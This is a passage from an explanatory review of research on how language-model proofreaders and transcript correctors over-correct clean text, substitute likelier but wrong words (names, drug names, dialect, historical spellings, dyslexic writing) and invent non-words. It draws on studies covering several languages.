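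|---|---|---|---|
| Language and factual errors | 0.72 | 0.28 | 56% |
| Language errors only | 0.47 | 0.24 | 56% |
| Factual errors only | 0.33 | 0.39 | 24% |
| No errors | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0% |

Some of these wrong edits are failed attempts to fix a real error, especially among the factual ones. But the rate of wrong edits stays between 0.24 and 0.39 even as the rate of real errors falls from 0.72 to zero. This also fits a test by Goto and colleagues, in which Gemma 2's precision on web text with few errors was about half its precision on learner writing.

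The same figures allow a rough estimate for a published professional text. At the confirmed error rate, 10,000 characters would contain about four errors. If GLM-4.7 found two-thirds of them, it would make fewer than three useful edits and about 33 unnecessary ones, so more than nine edits in ten would be unnecessary. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the commercial products surely missed some errors. But even if the text had four times as many errors, about three edits in four would be unnecessary.

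This is a problem for careful writers who want a last check before sending something. They have the least to gain from a correction, and they must read through dozens of changes to find the few that matter.

### Human proofreaders and models on the same essays

People also change more than they need to, so comparing models with professionals is useful. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) used 656 short argumentative essays by college students in ten Asian countries and regions. Five professional proofreaders had already edited the essays for an earlier project. For the study, three models edited the same essays: GPT-4o, which was widely used in ChatGPT at the time, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B.

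Both the proofreaders and the models had instructions to edit errors and "inappropriate wording" so that the essays became fully intelligible. The researchers then measured features of the essays' vocabulary and sentence structure before and after editing.

The human proofreaders left the students' vocabulary almost unchanged. On average, the number of different words in an essay rose by 0.6 after human editing, by 20 after editing by GPT-4o and by about 17 with each of the small models. GPT-4o added only about six words to the total length and DeepSeek-R1 8B cut 15, so the models must have replaced many repeated words with new ones. They also chose rarer and more abstract words and added adjectives, which the human proofreaders hardly did.

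One student wrote that something would "become the social problem", and a model changed this to "a significant social problem". Changing "the" to "a" corrected an error, but adding "significant" was an over-correction, because the phrase is correct without it and the word makes the student's claim stronger. In another essay, a model changed "I often can smell" to "I often catch a whiff", when reordering the words to "I can often smell" would have been enough.

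The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human proofreaders were asked not to "rewrite" the essays by adding content or changing the organisation, but Sung and colleagues left this out of the instruction to the models. The phrase "inappropriate wording" also permits more changes than a plain request for correction does. The researchers kept 15 of 192 measures, and one reason for dropping a measure was that it showed no noticeable differences. The results therefore show where the models and the humans differed most, and don't give an overall rate of over-correction.

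The missing instruction probably doesn't fully explain the over-correction. A ban on new content doesn't obviously forbid replacing a repeated word with a synonym, yet the proofreaders rarely did so. The three models also generally changed the same essays in similar ways, which suggests a shared tendency.

Human proofreaders, however, also differ in how much they change. When the five proofreaders edited the same eight essays, the average number of words they edited ranged from 40 to almost 60. Sung and colleagues also cite a study by Nigel Harwood in which 14 proofreaders made between 113 and 472 changes to one student's essay. Some of those changes introduced errors. Some human proofreaders may therefore edit more heavily than a chatbot would.

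There is less evidence about scientific writing. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compares corrections by a human editor, Grammarly and U-M GPT, an AI tool that the University of Michigan runs for its members. The texts came from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers in sexual and reproductive health. Most researchers in low-income countries can't afford a professional editor, so they have a strong reason to use a chatbot. But the comparison is preliminary, and two papers are too few to estimate how often a model over-corrects scientific prose.

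### Can models tell when a sentence is correct?

Models may over-correct because they can't recognise correct text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) tested something close to this by asking 53 models whether single sentences in 30 languages had any grammar or spelling issues, yes or no. Half the sentences were correct. The models didn't have to correct anything, so the test measures false alarms rather than over-corrections.

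On average, the models wrongly flagged 46% of the correct sentences. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which had the best overall results, wrongly flagged 42% and 38%.

The sentences behind these poor results were deliberately difficult. Professional linguists wrote them to fool language models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models got it wrong. Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 ordinary sentences. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the difficult sentences and 0.94 on the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 and 0.68.

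If a model's mistakes are evenly split between false alarms and missed errors, a score of 0.94 means it wrongly flags about 3 in every 100 correct sentences, and a score of 0.68 means about 16. The real rates on everyday text could be somewhat higher, because the set of ordinary sentences left out any that two or more of the five test models had misjudged.

The models in *M-GATE* also missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. They flagged 45% of all the sentences, although half contained an error. In most languages, the linguists who wrote the test found it harder to write correct sentences that models would flag than incorrect ones that models would miss.

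This differs from the Chinese results, where models kept finding things to change in clean paragraphs, perhaps because the models were asked a different question. A model asked whether a sentence contains an error can answer "no". A request to correct a text suggests that there is something to correct, and a model can always find a word to replace with a more formal one. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different languages and mostly different models. A better test would give the same models the same clean sentences twice, once with the yes-or-no question and once with a correction request.

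## Wrong substitution: a likelier word in place of the intended one

Most over-corrections don't change a sentence's meaning, but a wrong substitution usually does, and it is easy to miss. In the library example, a reader can see that "libriaries" is a mistake, but "The country may close two libraries" looks correct.

### Correction as a guess about what someone meant

Correcting a word means working backwards from what the user typed to what the user meant. Researchers often describe this with the noisy-channel model. A writer has a text y in mind, something distorts it on the way to the page, and the corrector sees only the result, x. The best guess is the y with the highest probability given x, and Bayes' rule gives that probability:

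P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y) / P(x)

Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the corrector can ignore it and choose the y that maximizes:

P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y) is the probability that the writer meant y, judging by everything except the typed word. It is higher for common words and for words that fit the context. P(x | y) is the probability that someone who meant y would type x.

Suppose a user types "Please send the invoice to Marth", meaning a colleague named Marthe. "Marth" is one letter short of both "Martha" and "Marthe", and Martha is much more common in English. The numbers in this table are invented, and the table leaves out other candidates such as "Mark".

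| Typed (x) | Possible meaning (y) | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Product, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marth | Martha | 0.01 | 0.002 | **20** |
| Marth | Marthe | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Marthe | Martha | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Marthe | Marthe | 0.0001 | 0.98 | **98** |
| Marthe | Marthe, if the name is 25 times rarer | 0.000004 | 0.98 | 3.9 |

"Marth" is one letter short of both Martha and Marthe, so a corrector picks Martha, which is 100 times more common. With no other context, that is the right choice, since about 99% of people who type "Marth" mean Martha. But it is wrong every time the colleague is called Marthe, so a corrector can be very accurate on average and still fail the same people repeatedly.

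If the user types "Marthe" correctly, the typed word is much stronger evidence, and the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of the right name. But with these numbers, the corrector still replaces a correctly typed "Marthe" if "Martha" is more than 0.98/0.0005 = 1,960 times as likely to begin with. In the last row it is 2,500 times as likely, so the corrector makes the change.

The same rule therefore causes two failures that look quite different to the user. It can change a misspelling into the wrong word, or change a correct but rare word, such as a surname, drug name, dialect form or old spelling, into a common one. Context can prevent both. If the message begins "Marthe has asked for the invoice", P(Marthe) rises sharply and the rule chooses the right word.

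A chatbot doesn't calculate these two probabilities separately. Its training text contains plenty of evidence about which words are common, but probably much less about how people mistype them, because writers and editors remove many typos before publishing. If a model uses the typing evidence badly, it will choose common words too often.

### Chinese corrections that went in the wrong direction

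Some early examples come from Chinese, where most spelling errors are real characters that sound or look like the intended ones. In *On the (In)Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Chinese Text Correction*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They told the models to change as little as possible and to keep each sentence the same length.

A writer who meant "When he walked up the mountain, he was very happy" got one character wrong, so the sentence read, roughly, "When he received up the mountain, he was very happy." GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the wrong character and changed two correct ones, which gave "When he received the mail, he was very happy." Li and colleagues call this a "wrong direction" error because the model corrects the wrong part of the sentence, which makes it grammatical but changes its meaning.

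Another learner wrote about attending a "misunderstanding" (*wùhuì*). The intended word was "dance" (*wǔhuì*), which sounds the same apart from the tone. ChatGPT tended to change it to "banquet" (*yànhuì*), which suits the verb "attend" but sounds much less like what the learner wrote. In terms of the formula, the high P(y) of "banquet" outweighed its low P(x | y).

Li and colleagues suggest that the models could name a character's pronunciation but couldn't use it to work out what someone had meant. The scores give this some support. On a standard set of 1,100 sentences, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 23.9 out of 100 on errors of sound and 41.4 on errors of shape, using a measure that weights precision and recall equally. A much smaller program with information about both sound and shape scored 80.5 and 93.3, but it was trained specifically for spelling correction, so pronunciation can't explain the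 whole difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo's two scores also moved much closer together, to 35.6 and 38.5, when Li and colleagues added two worked examples to the instruction.

Human judges also checked the outputs for these sentences. Where the reference correction was good, 87.5% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs had no typos, but only 78.7% also kept the original meaning. So about one output in eleven had no typos but changed the meaning. This fell to about one in seventeen with the two examples, and was about one in eighty for the specialised program. The results are for a 2023 model and include every kind of meaning change, but they show how much a check for typos alone can miss.

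### Checking corrections against a recording

Wrong substitutions are easier to count in dictated speech and scanned pages than in typed text, where only the user knows the intended words. A person can transcribe the recording or the page, and researchers can then check each change against that transcript.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, did this for speech. Their main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that accepts both text and audio. They ran the tests between March and August 2026 on three collections of speech:

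- 3,000 Russian sentences about ten scientific fields, read by a synthetic voice
- 300 passages from Russian audiobooks
- 300 English medical dictations

After they removed cases with missing outputs, 2,260, 270 and 284 remained.

Gemini corrected two transcripts of each recording, its own first draft and one from a conventional speech recogniser. It corrected each transcript twice, once from the text alone and once with the recording too. Correcting from the text alone is closer to what a chatbot does with pasted text.

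The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true text. Kudryavtsev and colleagues split any change in this rate into three parts. Let W be the number of words in the true text. REP is the number of words that were wrong before correction and right after it, and DAM is the number that were right before and wrong after. I is the number of extra words. Then:

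improvement in error rate = REP/W − DAM/W + (I before − I after)/W

In a constructed example, the speaker says "patient reports loss of hair", the transcript has "patient report loss of hair", and the model corrects this to "patient reports loss of hearing". The model has repaired one word and damaged another, so REP = 1 and DAM = 1. The error rate is 20% both before and after, although the recorded symptom has changed from hair loss to hearing loss.

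Kudryavtsev and colleagues also report break-rates, or how often correction put an error into an error-free transcript.

| Speech | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with recording | Recogniser's transcript, text only | Recogniser's transcript, with recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian science, synthetic voice | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
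| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

When Gemini corrected its own drafts from the text alone, it introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of the correct ones, although its instructions were to correct only likely recognition mistakes and to leave a passage unchanged if unsure. When it also had the recording, it introduced errors into between 1% and 3%.

In one of the medical dictations, the draft correctly had "loss of hair", but Gemini, working without the recording, changed it to "loss of hearing". In another, the speaker named oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. As in the Marthe example, the model replaced a correct phrase in one case and changed an existing error into the wrong real word in the other.

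Changing "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" doesn't affect the error rate, because the word was wrong before and is still wrong. But the new mistake is more dangerous, because a pharmacist who reads "oxyconosol" will probably ask what it means, while "oxycontin" looks like a normal prescription.

The model's knowledge of common words and names also makes many good corrections possible. Given a draft with "forxa 10 mg tablet" and no recording, Gemini changed "forxa" to "forxiga", the drug the speaker had named. When it also had the recording, it left "forxa" unchanged. A corrector that never guessed would avoid errors like "oxycontin" but also miss corrections like "forxiga".

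### What the overall error rate hides

Correcting Gemini's own drafts from text alone lowered the error rate by 0.38 percentage points on the audiobooks and 0.88 on the medical dictation, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The correction broke about one correct transcript in seven, although these figures alone would make it look harmless or slightly helpful.

Similarly, the overall error rate doesn't show the benefit of the recording. On medical dictation, correcting with the recording did 1.72 points less damage than correcting from text alone. But it also made 0.74 points fewer repairs and left 1.08 points more extra words, so the overall error rates were almost the same. Many of the extra words were harmless. Of the 182 in the drafts, 77 were halves of words written as one in the true text, such as "post operative" for "postoperative".

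The results on synthetic Russian speech are the best evidence that the damage comes largely from replacing whole words. Text-only correction of Gemini's drafts roughly doubled the share of wrong words, from 2.4% to 5.1%, but nearly quadrupled the share of wrong characters, from 0.67% to 2.57%. Changing only a letter or two in each word wouldn't have raised the share of wrong characters so much. The share of technical terms that were correct also fell, from 69.0% to 66.1%, as the noisy-channel account predicts, since technical terms are rare and their replacements are usually more common.

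The break-rates call for caution. For the two collections of natural speech, they are based on few error-free transcripts and include harmless changes, such as joining two halves of a compound. The synthetic speech gives a larger sample, but 79% of the drafts were already perfect, so the model could not improve most of them, only damage them.

The instructions also differed between the two versions. With the recording, Kudryavtsev and colleagues asked Gemini to transcribe the speech, using the existing text as a guide. Without the recording, they asked it to edit the text and set stricter limits. The stricter instruction should have reduced damage, so it probably doesn't explain the high text-only break-rates, but it may have prevented some good repairs. In one case, the speaker said "seizure" and the recogniser wrote "see you soon". Gemini fixed this with the recording, but the text-only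 instruction ruled out deleting words, which this repair required. An instruction's wording can make a large difference by itself. When Gemini simply transcribed the medical recordings a second time with a different instruction, its error rate fell by 2.53 points.

The break-rates with the recording may also be low because Gemini, when given its own draft to correct, transcribed the speech again instead. This would usually produce the same words. The recogniser's transcripts are a fairer test because Gemini hadn't written them. The recording helped with these too, though much less on the natural speech.

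Voxtral-Small-24B, an open model from the French company Mistral, rarely edited its drafts when it didn't have the recording, and reduced the errors in only 1.5% to 3.8% of faulty drafts, against 24% to 28% for Gemini. Giving it the recording sometimes reduced damage and sometimes increased it. OpenAI's GPT Audio had the recording and still made the recogniser's transcripts worse on two of the three collections, with break-rates of 21.3% and 31.4%. A model can therefore have a high break-rate with the recording or avoid one without it, and much depends on how readily the model edits.

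The rates don't apply directly to an email or an essay. A speech recogniser often produces fluent phrases that sound like the true words, such as "see you soon", while someone typing is more likely to hit the wrong key or leave out a letter. Words that look fine are also more likely to be wrong in a recogniser's output than in typed text, where the writer chose them, so a model told that a text was typed should change fewer of them. That might lower the rate for typed text, but a long essay gives a model many more chances to make a wrong change than a short dictation does.

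### Old spellings and modern words

Scanned historical documents raise the same problem, because old words can look like errors. Libraries hold millions of scanned pages with errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image into text, and many would like to use language models to correct these errors. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four teams tried this on English, French and German newspapers and books from the 17th to the 20th century. The teams did not see the original pages.

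Ehrmann and colleagues warn that a model that silently modernizes vocabulary alters a historical source. They didn't count how often this happened, and they ignored some old letterforms, capital letters and punctuation when scoring because they mainly wanted to make the text searchable. Their results are better evidence about over-correction in general than about wrong substitution.

Most of the systems did better than leaving the text alone. The best one, from the French national library and Mistral, reduced the overall character error rate from 2.26% to 0.50% and improved the great majority of the texts. Its developers had trained a 24-billion-parameter model on historical documents and added an automatic check that sent suspicious corrections back for another attempt. The team reports that the check flagged 42% of corrections at first and 6% after the retries. Some of those flags may have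 been false alarms, but even a specially trained model seems to have needed a lot of supervision.

The gains were smallest on text that was already good. The best system removed about a quarter of the errors on the cleanest set of German book pages and 85% on the noisiest. One team used a small general model, Qwen3 8B, and told it to preserve historical spelling. The model improved many more French texts than it harmed, but the overall error rate for French rose slightly, from 1.76% to 1.85%. The texts it harmed must have been longer, or it must have harmed them much more than it improved the others.

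In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 200 passages from 18th-century English publications and 200 from old Finnish newspapers. The English texts use the long s (ſ) where modern English has an ordinary s, and the Finnish ones often have w where modern Finnish has v. GPT-4o tended to write the modern letters, and the paper shows how much this can affect the results.

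| Change in character errors after correction | Old and modern letters count as the same | Old letters must stay |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1% fewer | 34.9% fewer |
| Finnish | 11.9% fewer | 10.1% more |

The model's output was the same in both columns. The first column suits someone who wants to search the archive, but a historian of spelling needs the second, where the Finnish text got worse. Kanerva and colleagues treat these letters as variants that don't affect the meaning, so this is the mildest form of the problem. Even the true text isn't enough to decide whether a change was wrong, because people want different things from it.

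Replacing a whole word is more serious. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, used Qwen3 8B to correct scans of Spanish scholarship about the Visigoths. Although their instructions included "Do not rewrite or summarize: only correct", the model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the similar Spanish word "poseedores". Elsewhere it left the error "vándulos" (for "vándalos", or Vandals) unchanged, though it might rarely have seen either "possessores" or "vándulos" in Spanish.

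Gómez Rey and colleagues tried this correction step with five text-extraction methods, and it lowered overall accuracy for all of them. For the best method, the share of correct characters fell from 98.7% to 82.8%. Not all of that drop came from substitutions, because the model sometimes wrote explanations instead of returning the text. The model was also small and had not been trained for the task.

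Newer and larger models can do much better when they decide on one word at a time. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), models modernized the spelling of 7,489 words from English texts of 1500 to 1650. About three-quarters of the words needed no change. Most models got more than 97% right, and the best, GLM-5.2, got 98%. But GLM-5.2 repeatedly changed proper names, including "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter", although the instruction said to leave them alone. The human annotators weren't perfect either, and changed "oft" to "often" where the model had reasonably kept "oft" as a valid English word.

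### Names

Names are especially prone to wrong substitution because a correct name can be rare and very similar to a common one. Grammar doesn't help, since "Smith" and "Smyth" fit the same sentences. Li and colleagues mention two abbreviations for Chinese universities, 市大 and 师大, which sound almost the same. Choosing the one the writer meant requires knowing which university the text is about.

Human writers also substitute wrong words. Most people type Japanese by sound and then choose from a list of characters, so they can easily pick the wrong ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined published correction notices and found that errors of this kind were most frequent in personal names. A wrong name in Japanese is therefore often a real name, and a corrector would need to know the person to fix it.

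A changed name is one of the hardest errors to notice in a corrected text. The sentence stays grammatical, and a proofreader who doesn't know the right name has no reason to question it. The writer would recognise the mistake, but only if they reread a part of the text that hadn't seemed to need checking.

### Dialect

Dialects have their own grammar, so a form that looks like an error in standard English may be correct and mean something specific. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly. If a model changes it to the more common "he is working", the sentence means that he is working at the moment.

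There is good evidence that models assign a higher probability to standard English, but much less evidence about how they handle a plain correction request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English and had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into standard English. They split each tweet in two and measured the probability each model assigned to the second half in either variety. Even when the first half was in African American English, all six models gave the standard continuation a higher probability on average.

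This test measures something close to P(y). The models weren't correcting anything, despite the paper's title, and a correction also depends on what the user typed. Part of the difference may also come from the translations, since text written by one language model may be easier for others to predict than a tweet. When the researchers asked the models directly which continuation fitted better, the results were mixed. After a first half in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard version 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the matching one 63.4% of the time.

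The difference in probability was largest for constructions such as "ain't nobody", where two negatives express one negation. A corrector that applies the rules of standard English could treat the negatives as cancelling out and so reverse the meaning.

Tests in which models convert text between the two varieties are a little closer to correction. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Deas and colleagues, in which models often lost the meaning and tone of African American English when they rewrote it in standard English. But those models were told to change the dialect. To find out how often correction causes the same losses, researchers would have to give models correct dialect text and ask them only to fix errors.

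People sometimes over-correct regional English as well. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* also tested how models judged prepositions in the speech of advanced Spanish-speaking learners of English. The best model was generally more tolerant than the human annotator and accepted phrases such as "I have been in Belfast". Some of the annotator's corrections reflected only regional differences or stylistic preference.

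### Dyslexic writing and errors that are real words

People with dyslexia often write a correctly spelled word that isn't the one they meant. Price and Wu (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, cite an estimate that 17% of the writing errors made by people with dyslexia are real words, such as "form" for "from". In one of the posts they collected from a dyslexia forum, the writer "got of to a good stare". A simple spellchecker would accept every word, but the writer clearly meant "got off to a good start".

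The noisy-channel formula shows why one corrector can't easily suit every writer. Suppose most people mistype "from" as "form" one time in 1,000. A corrector should then change "form" to "from" only if "from" is about 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. For a writer who makes this mistake and its reverse one time in 20 each, the threshold falls to 19. Using the high threshold for everyone will miss many of this writer's errors, while using the low one will change correct words in other people's texts, especially rare words.

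Price and Wu tested translation, which, like correction, requires working out which word the writer meant. In August 2024 they gave GPT-3.5 and the translation services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft English text with added errors typical of dyslexic writing, and compared the French translations with those of the original text. Translations got steadily worse as the number of errors rose. For most of the services, real-word errors did more harm than confused letters.

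GPT-3.5 generally performed best, but it could still go badly wrong. It translated "The technology is there to do ti", where "ti" was a misspelling of "it", into French that means roughly "technology is hitting it head on". Google's and Microsoft's services tended to copy misspellings into the translation. When "American Civil Liberties Union" was misspelled as "American Cavil Liberties Union", both kept "Cavil". Keeping the error makes the translation worse in one sense, but a reader can at least see that something is wrong with the name.

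Direct evidence on correction also suggests that wrong word choices are much harder to correct than misspellings. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model each corrected about 95% of spelling errors, but only 41%, 38% and 23% of wrong nouns, respectively. The real difference may be smaller if the reference corrections left out some acceptable nouns. The test wasn't specifically about dyslexia.

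*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, found only a few papers that tested large language models on misspelled text, and the models in those papers did worse on it. Price and Wu also cite a 2011 estimate that text by people with dyslexia made up 0.005% of the web, so models may have seen few examples of the errors these writers make.

A person with dyslexia may also find it harder to catch a wrong substitution. Someone who types "form" for "from" can easily overlook the same swap in the corrected version, particularly when every word is spelled correctly and the sentence reads smoothly.

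## Invented words

Invented words are neither existing words nor the user's own names or terms. They are usually easier to catch than wrong substitutions because a spellchecker will flag them. However, an unfamiliar word in a corrected text isn't always invented, as these constructed examples show.

| Typed | Returned | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| two libaries | two libriaries | Invented a word |
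| two libaries | two libaries | Copied the user's error |
| keen libarygoers | keen librarygoers | Repaired a new but legitimate compound |
| by the inglenok | by the inglenook | Restored a rare dictionary word for a fireside corner |
| the Bookwagn | the Bookwagon | Corrected the user's own name for a mobile library |

Few dictionaries contain "librarygoers", but it follows the pattern of "churchgoers" and any reader will understand it. But if the model coins a word when the language already has the one the user meant, that counts as an invented word even if it follows all the rules. The model can only recognise the name "Bookwagon" if the user has spelled it correctly elsewhere in the text.

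There is much less direct evidence about invented words than about over-correction. Researchers seem to have hardly ever counted such words in corrected text, and most of the useful numbers come from other tasks, such as translation and free writing.

### A nonsense word in North Sámi

The clearest example of an invented word in a correction comes from North Sámi, an Indigenous language of Norway, Sweden and Finland with about 20,000 speakers. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025), in *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, asked ChatGPT to correct 101 sentences. One sentence contained *dáinnalágiin* ("in this way"), which is officially spelled as two words, *dáinna lágiin*. ChatGPT only needed to add a space, but it returned *dáidnalaččat*, which isn't a word.

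It looks like one, though, because it starts much like the user's word and has a common North Sámi ending, as in *sápmelaččat*, the word for the Sámi people.

Pirinen and Wiechetek describe non-words as a common type of error for ChatGPT but don't say how many there were. ChatGPT had a precision of 17%, meaning that about five in six of its corrections were wrong, and a recall of 13%. GramDivvun, a checker based on grammar rules, had a precision of 58% and a recall of 60%. The comparison may favor GramDivvun, because the researchers belong to the group that develops it.

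GramDivvun is much less likely to invent a word because it builds its corrections from a dictionary and a set of rules. But it can wrongly change words it doesn't know. For example, it changed the name "Hijiri" to "Hiiri", while ChatGPT left the name alone.

ChatGPT's explanations didn't make its errors easier to catch. One gave *heivehit* as the correction for *heivehit*, and the list of corrections didn't always match the corrected text. Errors that are hard to catch are a particular problem in North Sámi, because many people speak the language well but have less practice writing it, so they may trust a plausible non-word.

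### How word pieces can produce a non-word

Since a chatbot writes in tokens, it can put together pieces that don't belong together. Suppose that a model has a single token for "libraries" but splits the misspelling "libaries" into "lib" and "aries". This split is made up, and the real one varies between models. An invented word could then arise as follows:

1. The model reads "lib" and "aries". Neither is the token for "libraries", so the model must have learned from other text that they are related.
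2. The model will probably write the single token "libraries", which is correct. But it may start with "lib" instead, because that matches the beginning of the user's word. This is a partial match.
3. The model can't take "lib" back, so it has to find a continuation. "Raries" would give the right word, and "aries" would copy the error.
4. If the model writes "ri" next, it may finish with the familiar ending "aries", which gives "libriaries".

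If a model starts the word with "lib" 5% of the time, and then continues with "riaries" 10% of those times, it will write "libriaries" once in 200 attempts on average. Chatbots usually choose among several likely tokens with some randomness, so they sometimes produce an unlikely sequence.

A model is fairly unlikely to get a common English word wrong because it can write the word as one token. It often has to build a rare or heavily inflected word from several tokens. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a four-token word has about a 96% chance.

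Some languages need many more tokens than English to express the same text. In *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual*, Kiulian, Polishko and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 needs about three times as many tokens for a Ukrainian sentence as for the same sentence in English. They suggest that one reason models invent words in a language may be that they have too few suitable tokens for it.

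There is good evidence that models combine familiar pieces into new words, and some evidence that they have incomplete information about the letters inside their tokens. But the link between splitting a misspelling into odd tokens and inventing a correction is an inference. Researchers could test it by giving a model misspellings that are equally far from the right word but split differently, and counting the non-words it returns.

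*Grammatical Error Correction and Style Transfer via Zero-shot Monolingual Translation*, a 2019 paper, describes a correction program for languages including Estonian and Latvian that sometimes combined the wrong word parts, even from different languages. The paper attributes these errors to the program's limited vocabulary of word parts but does not test this explanation.

Researchers can also study the role of word pieces by removing them. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) compares Icelandic correctors, including ByT5, which reads text in units of about one letter, and mT5, a related model that uses word pieces. After both were trained on the same collection of real errors, ByT5 had an F0.5 of 0.45 on a general test and 0.38 on writing by people with dyslexia, while mT5 had 0.31 and 0.17.

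A third model weakens this seemingly strong case against word pieces. It also used them, but it had already learned to translate between Icelandic and English, and it scored 0.40 and 0.37. Earlier training in a language can apparently make up for most of the disadvantage. The scores also cover every kind of error, so they don't measure how often each model invented words. A model that writes letter by letter could still invent one, since it can write any string.

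### A garbled word and its correction

A chatbot can also replace a garbled word with real words that partly match it. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, had GPT-4 correct automatic transcripts of people with speech impairments and told it to make minimal changes. One person had said "open Duolingo" (a language-learning app), and the speech recogniser wrote "OPEN GULAMNBA". GPT-4 returned "OPEN GULAMNBA CORRECTED TEXT OPEN GYM NBA".

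GPT-4 copied "GULAMNBA" from the transcript rather than inventing it, then added a label and a guess made of real words. The guess, "open gym NBA", keeps the G, the M and the "NBA" of the garbled string, but it is an unlikely thing to say to a phone. The word error rate rose from 50% to 300% because the output had five extra words.

GPT-4 could also do very well with garbled text, correctly turning "SEESEVENTY SE E EE SEENT EIGEIGHT" into "SEVENTY EIGHT". On average, its corrections lowered one recogniser's word error rate from 31.1% to 24.3% but raised that of OpenAI's Whisper from 34.7% to 41.0%. Phukon and colleagues note that GPT-4's good corrections tended to be small changes, while its bad ones were often long passages with little relation to the transcript.

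### New words from GPT-2 and later models

The most detailed study of how a model forms new words is *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021), which examined GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers had GPT-2 continue passages of web text and looked for words that did not appear in the 7.7 billion words it had learned from. About 2.2 words in every 1,000 were new, the same rate as in text written by people. Many were names, numbers or bits of computer code, which would not count as mistakes.

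By the researchers' count, 96% of GPT-2's new words were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text, and 72 of its 74 new plurals had the right ending. The exceptions resemble what a bad correction might produce. As an adjective for the Pentagon, GPT-2 wrote "Pentagorean" in one passage and "Pentagran" in another, although "Pentagonian" was in its training text. It also wrote "efforteless" and "oceansic".

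In one passage, GPT-2 had to continue a text containing *torero*, a Spanish word for a bullfighter, and wrote "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros". It seems to have treated the "tore" in *torero* as the past tense of "tear" and replaced it with other forms of the verb. This is good evidence that a model can keep part of a word and replace the rest with something familiar, as in the "libriaries" example.

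But word pieces may also prevent mistakes. Human text contained far more typos than GPT-2's, and McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because people type one letter at a time. A model that writes "libraries" as one token can't leave out a letter. GPT-2 was also writing freely, so it had no misspelled word to copy.

Later chatbots seem to be about as good as people at adding endings to words they have never seen. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested this with made-up words in Catalan, English, Spanish and Greek. In English, some people changed "fomputer" to "computer" or made typing errors, but the models did neither. In Catalan, both people and models sometimes missed a spelling change and wrote "fronjes" instead of "fronges". This skill helps a chatbot handle words a user has made up, but it also makes the chatbot's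 own inventions look more convincing.

According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), earlier studies found that models could spell out a word from start to finish but, without special training, had too little information about its individual letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) cites research in which models did worse than people on spelling tasks, and proposes adding information about letters to each token. It also cites a finding that these difficulties weren't related to how common a word was in the training text, so rarity may not be the whole explanation.

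Most of that research dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But a model can correct most English misspellings without much information about the letters in words. GPT-4o corrected about 95% of spelling errors, perhaps partly because its training data contained many of the same misspellings. Information about letters would matter more for misspellings that weren't in the training data, which are probably more common in languages with less text online.

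### Languages with many word forms or little text

The best count of invented words comes from translation into Irish. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4.0 and its smaller version, 4.0 Mini, translate two science articles and a technical talk. They counted the nouns and verbs in the translations that don't exist in Irish, and found 21 from the larger model and 52 from the smaller one.

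The study reports 0.86 invented words per 1,000 tokens for the larger model and 2.14 for the smaller one. But its token count averages more than 100 per sentence, which seems far too high. Measured by sentence, the larger model invented about one word in every 11 sentences and the smaller one about one in every four.

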